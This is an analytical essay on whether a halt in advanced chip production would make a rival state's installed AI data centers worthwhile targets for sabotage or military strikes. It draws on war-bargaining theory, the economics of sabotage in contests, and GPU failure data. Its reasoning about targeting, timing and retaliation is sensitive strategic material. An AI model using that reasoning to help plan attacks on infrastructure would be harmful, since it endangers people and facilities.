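# Why frozen chip supply could make a rival's existing AI clusters a target for sabotage or strikes

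## What is an AI cluster, and how could the supply of new chips stop?

If the world stopped making advanced AI chips, the chips already running in data centers would become a fixed stock, and no state could increase its share much by building more. Destroying part of a rival's share, by sabotage or military strike, would then be one of the few quick ways to gain a relative advantage. This would make a rival's AI clusters more valuable targets than they are while new chips keep arriving, although an attack would be less attractive if the rival could copy its trained models easily, repair the damage or retaliate.

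An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs the same simple arithmetic operations on many numbers at once, which is most of the work in running an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An AI cluster is a large number of accelerators networked to work as one machine, in one data center or across several.

Clusters are used to train AI models and to run them. Training passes huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. A model often has hundreds of billions of weights, and anyone with access can copy them like any other file. Running the finished model, for instance to answer questions or write software, is called inference. Training and inference both need accelerators, so a state's installed compute (the total capacity of the accelerators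 it already has running) limits how large a model it can train and how many copies it can run.

### Where the chips come from

Most companies that design accelerators own no chip factories, or fabs. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft design the circuits, and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, prints them on silicon wafers. All five use Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), as the analyst Ben Thompson described in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025). Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, uses the Chinese foundry SMIC.

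Estimates of Taiwan's share of fabrication vary with what counts as advanced. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store, at 62 percent. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, says TSMC alone makes more than 90 percent of advanced chips. The difference hardly matters for accelerators, because TSMC makes almost every leading one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The fabs depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

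A processor this fast needs memory close by, so it shares a package with high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* estimates that memory rose from about half of an accelerator's component cost at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and the newer B300 has 288.

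Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a shared base, with far denser connections than a circuit board allows. Nearly all of this work happens in Taiwan. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, relies on that fact when it uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips end up. An accelerator with an American design, Korean memory and Dutch machinery behind it may therefore still have to pass through Taiwan before it reaches a customer.

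The chip supply chain has little spare capacity. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that customers saw TSMC's chips as a bigger bottleneck than electricity (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*).

### Ways the supply could stop

War over Taiwan is the most obvious way the supply of new chips could stop. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade would stop chip factories there from shipping finished chips or receiving materials, and an invasion would probably wreck the factories even if no one targeted them. China could also destroy them with missiles without invading.

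The supply could also stop if Taiwan's defenders destroyed its chip plants. A 2021 article in the US Army War College's quarterly proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's plants so that an invader would gain nothing from them. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later took up the idea and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in July 1940, which kept the ships out of German hands.

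The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* raises three objections to such a threat. China wanted to control Taiwan before the chip industry existed, so losing the fabs would be unlikely to restrain Beijing. Threatening to destroy the industry Taiwan is most proud of also feeds Chinese propaganda and weakens Taiwanese willingness to resist. Finally, destroying the fabs is unnecessary, because a captured fab could not even maintain its existing equipment without constant support from American and allied toolmakers. Kumar adds that ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely.

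TSMC's dependence on toolmakers is a good argument against the threat, but it also makes a freeze more likely. If a captured TSMC cannot run without Western support, chip production there would stop even if the invasion left every fab standing.

Supply could also fail without a war. Taiwan lies in an earthquake zone, and chipmaking uses gases and minerals that come from few places. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, put China's share at more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy and about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls self-sufficiency unrealistic for the US industry but argues that reserves and second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage. An earthquake or an embargo would probably interrupt production rather than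 end it.

Thompson argued in 2025 that China might have a reason to cause the stoppage. As long as Chinese companies needed TSMC, Beijing had a strong motive to leave Taiwan alone. American export controls then cut those companies off. Huawei learned to manage with SMIC's older process, while the American AI industry still depended completely on Taiwan. China would normally gain by waiting, since its military and industrial position improves each year, but if American AI might come to matter in war, acting sooner would be prudent.

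In January 2026 he argued in Stratechery that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to remove TSMC. He would therefore sell China Nvidia chips and let Huawei manufacture at TSMC, while denying Chinese fabs the tools to replace TSMC.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) add in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that the incentive to cut off Taiwan is strongest before TSMC's American plants can meet more of American demand, because a cutoff will achieve less after that. They also give reasons to doubt that China would act on this incentive. Politics will matter more than chips in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. China's economy is fragile, its armed forces have little combat experience, and its leaders may not believe that a decisive form of AI is close.

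That last doubt seems to me the crux, or it would if Thompson's claim were unconditional.

His claim applies only if Chinese leaders come to think that American AI is about to become decisive. It also concerns only new chips. Removing TSMC would stop the American stock from growing but leave the chips already installed in place.

### A partial and uneven freeze

Few events would stop all chip production worldwide at once. Export controls already partly freeze supply, but only for China, and the loss of Taiwan's production would still leave some capacity in three other countries.

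In 2025, TSMC's Arizona plant began making chips of the kind Nvidia uses, but they go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect no meaningful American independence from Taiwan before 2030. Intel has a promising advanced process but few outside customers for it, and moving a chip design to a new foundry takes years. In South Korea, Samsung runs a foundry that once made chips for Nvidia. The country also produces most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but that memory is of little use to an accelerator maker without processors.

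China would still have Huawei and SMIC, but their output is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and at perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei loses access to foreign memory. If Nvidia's supply were cut off, however, this output could make up a large share of the world's remaining supply of new accelerators. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* similarly argues that a war would cut everyone off from Taiwan's output but disrupt Chinese production less. SMIC still relies on Western equipment, so a wider embargo could limit its production too.

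The United States has more to lose than China from a Taiwan-only cutoff, at least in AI computing, because it receives most of the new chips and has no substitute at scale. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* treats a conflict in the Taiwan Strait as a threat to the future of the American AI industry. China would lose imports too. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 US rule could permit the sale of up to one million Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

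Across the whole economy, though, China is more exposed to semiconductor supply shocks than the United States. Epoch AI estimated that it is 2.7 times as exposed, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A Chinese government that removed TSMC from the supply chain to slow American AI would therefore have to accept heavy damage to its own industry, which Thompson largely leaves out of the argument.

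### How much compute is installed, and where

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They cover chips delivered, including some not yet in use and some that owners have since retired.

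Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the world's total AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In May, Josh You (2026) put the total at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Growth has since slowed somewhat, to 2.6-fold in a year, according to the November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

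If the stock was 17 to 20 million at the end of 2025, growth at that rate would bring it to about 45 to 50 million at the end of 2026. About 60 percent of the world's AI compute would then be less than a year old.

Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent to all other countries. The American share of new compute reportedly reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has 18 percent of the chips by number, more than its share of compute, because many of its chips are weaker models.

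Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). China's share by location is higher, at about 10 percent, and smuggling explains much of the gap because the ownership count omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a Chinese total of some 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped that much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

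On these numbers, the United States would enter a freeze with about seven times China's compute. Huawei could not make enough chips to close that gap soon. If Nvidia still supplies about 60 percent of new capacity, Huawei would produce less than 0.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and at that pace China would need around forty years to match the American stock. The forty years illustrates the size of the gap and is not a forecast, because Chinese factories could expand and old chips wear out within years rather than decades.

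## Why would a freeze make destroying a rival's clusters worthwhile?

The argument that a freeze would make a rival's clusters worth destroying applies to a state in the lead as well as to one that is behind. It has five premises:

1. The amount of compute a state can run affects its economic and military power.
2. What counts is how much a state has compared with its rivals, more than the amount itself.
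3. A state that loses accelerators during a freeze cannot replace them.
4. Neither state can pull ahead by building more.
5. Each state can reach at least some of the other's clusters, by sabotage or by a kinetic strike.

If all five hold, the relative gain from an attack lasts as long as the freeze does. Retaliation and the risk of a wider war could still far outweigh that gain.

Published authors have argued for the premises about power, relative position and reach. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two competing states and assumes that a state's power in AI depends on its total computing capacity. Each state tries to increase its own capacity and degrade the other's.

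*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, illustrates why compute might matter so much by comparing two ways of looking for a new code-breaking method. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea in a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of these may be worthless, but one good candidate is enough when answers are easy to check, and a state with more accelerators can make more attempts.

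Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more doubtful that AI advances would quickly produce military dominance. They cite Ding and Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that this was unlikely. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and better software alone does not produce them.

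The same paper makes a good case that relative position matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single level of AI may be decisive. A state might need to be far ahead, say at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, before it could dominate the rival. If so, the weaker state can stay safe without the best AI, as long as it keeps the leader from getting too far ahead. Slowing the leader down would work as well for this as speeding up its own progress.

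The premise that a state's compute matters relative to its rival's is plausible for military and intelligence uses, and for any race to build AI that would give a decisive advantage, but not for most of the work that accelerators do today. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, gains nothing when a foreign data center is destroyed.

Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as evidence that clusters are within reach of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no one can currently reliably prevent sabotage or missile strikes by a capable state.

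The premises about replacing losses and building ahead are inferences from the condition of the chip supply chain. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a state that is short of accelerators acquires more, which arrive after a delay, so it can eventually replace those it loses. A freeze would prevent this replacement, though a partial freeze would only limit it, since Huawei or Samsung might still be making some chips.

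### How long a loss would last

To see how much replacement matters, suppose a state has 100 units of compute and plans to double its stock every ten months. This is slightly slower than Epoch AI's latest estimate for the world, where the stock doubles in just under nine months. An attack destroys 30 units, but new chips keep arriving as planned.

The state is back to its original 100 units in under four months. After ten months it has 170 of a planned 200 units, a 15 percent shortfall. After twenty months it has 370 of a planned 400, a 7.5 percent shortfall, and is only about one month behind its plan. It never makes up the 30 lost units, but they matter less as new ones arrive.

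Under a complete freeze, the state still has 70 units two years after the attack, so the missing share stays at 30 percent. If the freeze is partial and the stock still doubles every forty months, the missing share shrinks, but more slowly than it would without a freeze.

| Months after the attack | Missing share if the stock doubles every 10 months | Missing share if it doubles every 40 months | Missing share in a complete freeze |
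|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 21% | 30% |
| 30 | 4% | 18% | 30% |

One can compare the attack's value in these cases by adding up the missing share of the rival's planned stock over time. With normal deliveries, the total is about 4.3 months, equivalent to switching off the whole planned stock for that long. If the attack comes at the start of a two-year freeze and normal growth then resumes, the total is about 11.5 months. By this measure, the freeze makes the same attack two to three times as valuable. That could change a close decision, but it would not justify an attack whose expected downsides were ten times its benefits.

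The example assumes that the attack doesn't change later deliveries. If a company pays for new accelerators with revenue from old ones, losing 30 percent of its clusters also reduces what it can buy next, so the gap closes more slowly or not at all. But a government could close the gap faster by redirecting other customers' chips to the victim. In a freeze there are no new chips to redirect, so the government could only draw on chips already installed elsewhere.

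### Why fabs are the better target while chips flow

With the same numbers, suppose the attacker leaves the rival's 100 units alone but stops its deliveries. After ten months the rival has 100 of a planned 200 units, so it is missing half its planned stock. After twenty months it is missing three-quarters.

After about four months, stopping deliveries does more damage than destroying 30 units. After ten months, it does as much damage as destroying all 100 accelerators the rival owned at the start, because either attack leaves the rival with 100 units instead of the planned 200. While the stock grows this fast, most of the compute a state will have in two years does not exist yet, and only an attack on production can take it away. This is why Ben Thompson's argument about a Chinese move against Taiwan concerned TSMC's fabs and not American data centers.

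Even while chips flow, a government may sometimes have reason to attack clusters rather than fabs. In a short war, it may care only about the next few weeks, when losing a fab would hardly affect its enemy's computing. Stopping TSMC would also cut off some of China's own chip supply, whereas an attack on an American company's cluster would mostly hurt that company and its customers.

Destroying an idle fab doesn't reduce the rival's existing stock of accelerators. It only prolongs the freeze, which an attacker might still want if the fab was close to restarting. In a one-sided freeze, the other side's working fabs would also remain valuable targets. Otherwise, only the installed accelerators are left to destroy.

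### What retaliation does to the gain

The victim may be able to strike back at the attacker's clusters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that state A has 60 units of compute, state B has 20 and state C has 10, and no one can buy more. B destroys half of A's stock, which leaves A with 30 units and cuts its lead over B from 3:1 to 1.5:1. A then destroys half of B's stock, which restores A's 3:1 lead and leaves B with 10 units, the same as C.

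A and B have lost 40 units of compute between them, and the ratio of A's compute to B's is unchanged. C has done nothing and now has as much compute as B. C's share of the three states' compute has risen from 11 percent to 20 percent. B began the exchange, and its share has fallen from 22 percent to 20 percent.

The general result is simple. Let *a* be the fraction of A's stock that B can destroy, and *b* the fraction of B's stock that A can destroy. After both attacks the ratio between them is

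A(1 − *a*) / B(1 − *b*).

This is the original ratio, A/B, multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). It is smaller than A/B only if *a* is larger than *b*, so B gains only if a larger fraction of A's stock than of B's is exposed to attack, whatever the sizes of the two stocks. If *a* is one-half and *b* is one-fifth, A ends with 30 units and B with 16, and the lead shrinks to a little under 2 to 1. If the fractions are swapped, A ends with 48 and B with 10, and the lead grows to nearly 5 to 1.

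A large lead is hard to destroy. If a rival had seven times as much compute as a state, which is roughly the American lead over China, the state would have to destroy 86 percent of the rival's stock to match it in compute, even if the rival never struck back. If the rival destroyed half of the state's stock in return, the state would have to destroy 93 percent.

These calculations measure relative position as a ratio, but it can also be measured as an absolute gap. In the example, the gap between A and B falls from 40 units to 20, although the ratio ends where it began. More importantly, B can gain from an exchange that leaves the ratio unchanged if it only wants to keep A below some threshold. If A needed 50 units to train a decisive model, B's attack would have prevented that, and B might accept losing 10 of its own units in return. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposed deterrence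 regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, depends on this kind of reasoning.

### Sabotage in contests

Economists have studied the choice between improving one's own performance and damaging someone else's, mostly in workplaces and sports. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, looked at firms that reward employees for outperforming one another, where an employee can get ahead by working harder or by making a colleague's work worse. Lazear concluded that somewhat more equal pay can be efficient because it reduces the gain from uncooperative behavior.

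Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, survey the research that followed. In the standard model, a contestant's expected payoff is

L + *p*W − *c*.

A contestant's expected payoff is the value of losing, plus the chance of winning times the extra value of winning, minus the cost of the contestant's efforts. Both productive effort and sabotage can raise the chance of winning, and both add to the cost. A contestant keeps adding sabotage until a little more would cost as much as the improved chance of winning is worth. A larger gap between the value of winning and losing therefore leads to more sabotage, and laboratory experiments confirm this.

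In a freeze, spending more on one's own clusters would do almost nothing to raise *p*. Effort would shift to lowering the rival's output if the two kinds of effort are substitutes, for instance because they compete for the same money and attention. But if the agency that plans attacks and the companies that build data centers have separate budgets, halting construction would not free resources for sabotage. The government's only added reason to attack would then be that the damage would last longer.

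Some evidence suggests that competitors substitute sabotage for productive effort when that effort yields less. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a study of German professional soccer by Deutscher and colleagues. Its model assumes that weaker teams gain less from productive play, and that productive play and fouling are substitutes. The model therefore predicts that weaker teams will foul more, and the match data supported this prediction. A freeze would reduce the return on productive effort far more sharply, and for both sides at once.

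*Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) comes closer still to the case of a freeze. In its two-stage model, contestants raise their productive effort only up to a certain level. Once they reach it, they respond to any further increase in the prize's value only with more sabotage. This limit comes from the contestants' own calculations about the prize rather than from a physical shortage, so the model supports the argument only by analogy.

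Sabotage is also less worthwhile when there are more contestants. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, described it as a "small number" phenomenon, and Amegashie (2013) explains why in an overview called *Sabotage in Contests*. A contestant who improves his own performance keeps all the benefit, but one who weakens a particular rival also helps every other contestant, which is how State C gains in the exchange example. The more contestants there are, the smaller the saboteur's share of the benefit.

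AI seems to have few major competitors. The United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the world's compute, so if one attacked the other, little of the benefit would go to anyone else. There is little experimental evidence on whether the number of competitors affects sabotage. One experiment found that it made no difference, but sabotage in that experiment harmed all opponents equally, so none could benefit from an attack on another and there was no reason to expect an effect.

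According to the survey, contestants also usually sabotage the strongest rival, which would make the United States the natural target. But they tend to sabotage less when the difference in ability is large, probably because it is less likely to change who wins. For example, British jockeys interfere with one another less in races between unequal horses. A sevenfold lead in compute may therefore discourage attacks unless the weaker side can do enormous damage.

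Laboratory subjects also sabotage less when the victim can find out who did it and retaliate. But when the target of retaliation can retaliate in turn, the damage can escalate.

All this evidence comes from settings where the penalty for sabotage is a lost prize, a sending-off or at worst a lost job. It is a reasonable guide to whether an incentive makes sabotage more or less likely, but we can infer little from it about whether a government would risk a war in response to such incentives.

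### Why a freeze might make war less likely

Political scientists who study war have a good reason to reject the argument so far. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that a war isn't explained by the fact that a state expects to gain more from it than it would lose. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to war. An explanation has to identify what stops them from agreeing on that settlement.

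Two rivals could both do better by making a deal than by attacking each other's clusters. Suppose A has 60 units of compute and B has 20, and that B can destroy half of A's stock while A can destroy one-fifth of B's. An exchange of attacks would leave A with 30 units and B with 16. If A instead gave B about 8 units, the ratio between them would be about the same, but A would have 52 units and B would have 28, and no one would have been killed. If B could really do that much damage, A would have good reason to offer it chips or some other concession.

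Fearon's main explanation for why such bargains fail is that states cannot always commit to keeping them. The clearest case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it is still relatively strong. The rising state wants to avoid war and may promise to be generous later, but no higher authority can stop it from demanding better terms for itself once it is stronger.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept even if it does not fear an attack by its rival. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled the Gulf's oil, it would have had great bargaining power over a country that relied on that oil. A state far behind in AI might similarly fear the bargaining power a rival would gain from its compute.

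In Fearon's model, the rising state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and later with probability *p*₂. The declining state's cost of war is *c*, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the states care about the future. The declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

If a freeze holds power constant, *p*₂ equals *p*₁. The left side of the condition is then negative and the right side is positive, so the condition fails however small the losses from war are.

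Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reached a more general result. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states in the preventive-war case, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the stakes that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 20 percent, the chance of winning has to shift by more than 25 percentage points. With no shift at all, there is no preventive war.

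A freeze makes the damage from an attack last longer, but it also removes the urgency to attack. If the United States keeps receiving more than three-quarters of new compute, China's relative position keeps getting worse, and a Chinese leader who feared the result would have reason to act soon. Generous and colleagues have this situation in mind when they warn that an "AI Gap" of several months could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure. If no one receives new chips, China's relative position next year is the same as this year's. The weaker state can wait, and it can negotiate without expecting its rival to grow stronger and then break the agreement.

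A deal over chips could itself shift power, because every accelerator A hands over would make B stronger and better able to demand the next one. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. They still avoid war, as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power. Accelerators suit such bargaining better than a mountain pass does, because they are easy to divide into small lots. The exception is again a threshold. If one more shipment would let B train a decisive model, the concession would cause a sudden jump in power, and in Powell's version a large enough jump leads to war.

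### What could still shift during a freeze

I think the objection refutes the simplest form of the argument, in which fixed hardware shares alone make an attack attractive. But Fearon's and Powell's conditions are about power, of which hardware is only one part.

AI software could keep improving during a freeze on chip supply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that future AI systems may find more efficient ways to train their successors, which might then find still better ones. A state with seven times its rival's compute could run many more AI researchers and experiments. If each improvement made the next one easier to find, that state's lead might widen quickly even without new chips.

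If software research let the leader keep extending its lead during a freeze, its rival would again have a motive to attack before falling further behind. The leader's clusters would be the obvious target, because the research would run on them. But the lead may not grow this way, because returns to further research may diminish and a state that is behind can copy or steal what the leader has developed, including model weights. The motive to attack returns only if software progress is both rapid and hard to copy.

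A freeze would also remove one of the leader's reasons not to attack, though it would not give the leader a reason to attack. Monteiro and Debs (2018) observe in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state does not start wars, because peace allows its relative power to grow. They add that history has important exceptions, such as Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Under a freeze, the United States could no longer expect to increase its hardware lead by waiting.

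Powell describes two other routes to war that don't require a trend in power, one of which is an advantage to striking first. A state that decides to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike first, which has the same effect as a sudden shift of power toward the rival. If fighting again destroys 20 percent of the stakes, a state's chance of winning would have to be more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when its rival does for this advantage to lead to war.

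Striking first at clusters may not give so large an advantage. Destroying a data center does little to prevent retaliation in the short run, because data centers do not launch missiles. Who attacks first would matter mainly if a warning gave the victim time to protect its accelerators. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more likely leave less room for agreement and so make other problems worse.

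Powell's other route to war is the cost of keeping the peace. A state may prefer one war to the permanent expense of deterring an attack, if the war would remove the threat. This argument applies better to a freeze than to normal conditions. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, criticize the usual theory of preventive war for failing to specify how fighting solves the commitment problem that caused it. While new chips are available, destroying clusters would not solve that problem, because the victim could rebuild and the attacker's fear would return. In a long freeze the victim could not rebuild, so an attack might solve the problem for years. However, the attack would have to destroy most of the rival's stock of chips, and the rival would still have its missiles.

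States may also fight because they misjudge each other, which is Fearon's second main explanation for war. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to exaggerate both. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that they create a significant risk of preemptive war, mostly because of commitment problems. A freeze would make hardware somewhat easier to judge, since analysts could count a stock that no longer changed, but software progress inside a rival's laboratories would be just as hard to see as before.

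Finally, no one would expect a freeze to last forever. The preventive motive would return as soon as both governments believed, for example, that new American fabs would reach full output in two years. China would again expect its rival to pull further ahead, as it did before the freeze, but it would now have two years of fixed shares in which to act.

The best target would also depend on the date. An attack on clusters at the start of the two-year freeze would have its full effect for two years, while the same attack a month before the end would have it for only a month before new deliveries began to make up the loss. Late in a freeze, the fabs about to open would again be the more valuable target.

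## How irreplaceable would the installed chips be?

The case for attacking clusters during a freeze depends on the victim being unable to replace destroyed accelerators. But accelerators also fail in normal use, so both sides' stocks would shrink even without attacks. The victim could also find substitutes for the lost chips, or use better software to get more work out of the rest.

### Failures that a restart clears

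Most published failure rates measure interruptions, which are far more common than dead chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training the model, covers 54 days on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. The GPUs ran in sync, so one fault could force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and Meta attributed about 59 percent of these interruptions to GPUs. Still, more than 90 percent of the time went to useful training, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

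Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites Meta's data for its claim that 9 percent of AI processors fail each year. The figure probably comes from the roughly 200 interruptions over 54 days that Meta blamed on faulty GPUs and their memory. That works out to 8 or 9 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, but Meta did not report how many of the faulty GPUs were beyond repair.

Meta's later figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs from all causes, compared with 17 for Llama 3. Faults in the GPUs themselves caused perhaps 3 to 5 of the 10. Some servers failed repeatedly, and Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven of them.

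*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a more extreme case from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance's monitoring system detected more than 38,000 explicit failures among 9,600 GPUs in three months, yet 97 percent of the time still went to useful training. If every failure had destroyed a GPU, the company would have had to replace the whole cluster about four times.

Nvidia's data separate software faults from hardware faults most clearly. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 weeks of inference on 918 Blackwell GPUs, a newer generation than the H100. It reports 5,762 restarts, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. In 4,443 of them, the model restarted on the same GPUs and the logs showed no serious hardware fault. The other 1,319 were ambiguous and could include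 some real hardware failures. Only three other episodes required a GPU reset, and a GPU that works after a reset does not need replacing.

### Chips lost for good

Permanent losses are harder to find in the data. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 848 older GPUs had 63,253 errors, about 60 percent of them from a single GPU. The most clear-cut kind of uncorrectable memory error affected six GPUs, which the operators probably replaced. If so, this one type of fault caused the loss of about 0.3 percent of the older GPUs a year.

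IBM's experience was worse. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month, often because the board holding the GPUs had failed. The vendor usually had to repair or replace the machine. At that rate, which is 24 percent a year, the permanent loss would be 3 percent of GPUs a year if each crash destroyed one of a server's eight GPUs, but closer to 24 percent if no one could repair the boards and all eight were lost.

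The loss rate in a freeze would therefore depend heavily on repair. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes in a simulation that recovery from a hardware failure takes three to five days, but notes that this may be too short when hardware is in high demand. With no new parts, recovery could take as long as the freeze lasts.

The longest record of GPU survival comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs from 2012 to 2019, and it has led to two very different estimates of how fast they wear out. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average life of 2.8 years from the Titan data and assumes that 30 percent of compute wears out each year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looks at the best-cooled part of the machine, where more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, 60 to 90 percent still worked,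 depending on their position, which implies a loss of 2 to 8 percent a year.

Goedecke's range is probably the better guide to a well-run modern cluster, because Titan had unusual hardware problems. Its operators reworked the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer, according to *GATE*. But modern accelerators draw more power than Titan's did, and Goedecke acknowledges that they may be less reliable.

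Cloud companies keep old accelerators for years when they can. The chief executive of Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had retired A100s, which date from 2020, only when they failed, Fintool reported. When companies do retire working chips, they often do so for economic reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more work per watt, so an old chip can become too expensive to run in a data center with limited power. In a freeze, there would be no newer chips to replace it.

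The evidence suggests that owners permanently lose about 5 percent of their chips a year, or somewhat less, while they can still get parts and repairs. Without parts and repairs, 10 percent a year is plausible. Both figures are rough because none of these studies counts how many H100s or Blackwells their owners scrapped.

| Permanent loss per year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
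|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% |

If wear removed 5 percent of compute a year, it would take seven years to remove as much as an attack that destroyed 30 percent. If both sides' chips wear out at the same rate, their relative position does not change. But if the United States lost 5 percent a year and China 10 percent, a sevenfold American lead would grow to more than ninefold in five years. China might well have the higher rate, since smuggled chips presumably come without Nvidia's repair service.

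Owners could slow the losses by using broken machines for parts. If 50 servers had dead GPU boards and another 50 had failed power supplies or network cards, technicians could combine them into 50 working servers. They could do less for a broken accelerator, because its memory is sealed in the same package as the processor. Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' data.

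Gentler use might also make chips last longer. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) compared two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 A100s. Technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in one cluster as in the other, possibly because its workloads were harder on the chips.

### Substitutes for new chips

The quickest replacements would be chips that a company had received but not yet installed. When the world's stock of chips is growing 2.6-fold a year, one month's deliveries equal about 8 percent of what is already running. A company with two months of deliveries in storage could therefore replace about half of a 30 percent loss. But buyers are short of chips, so few are likely to keep that many in storage.

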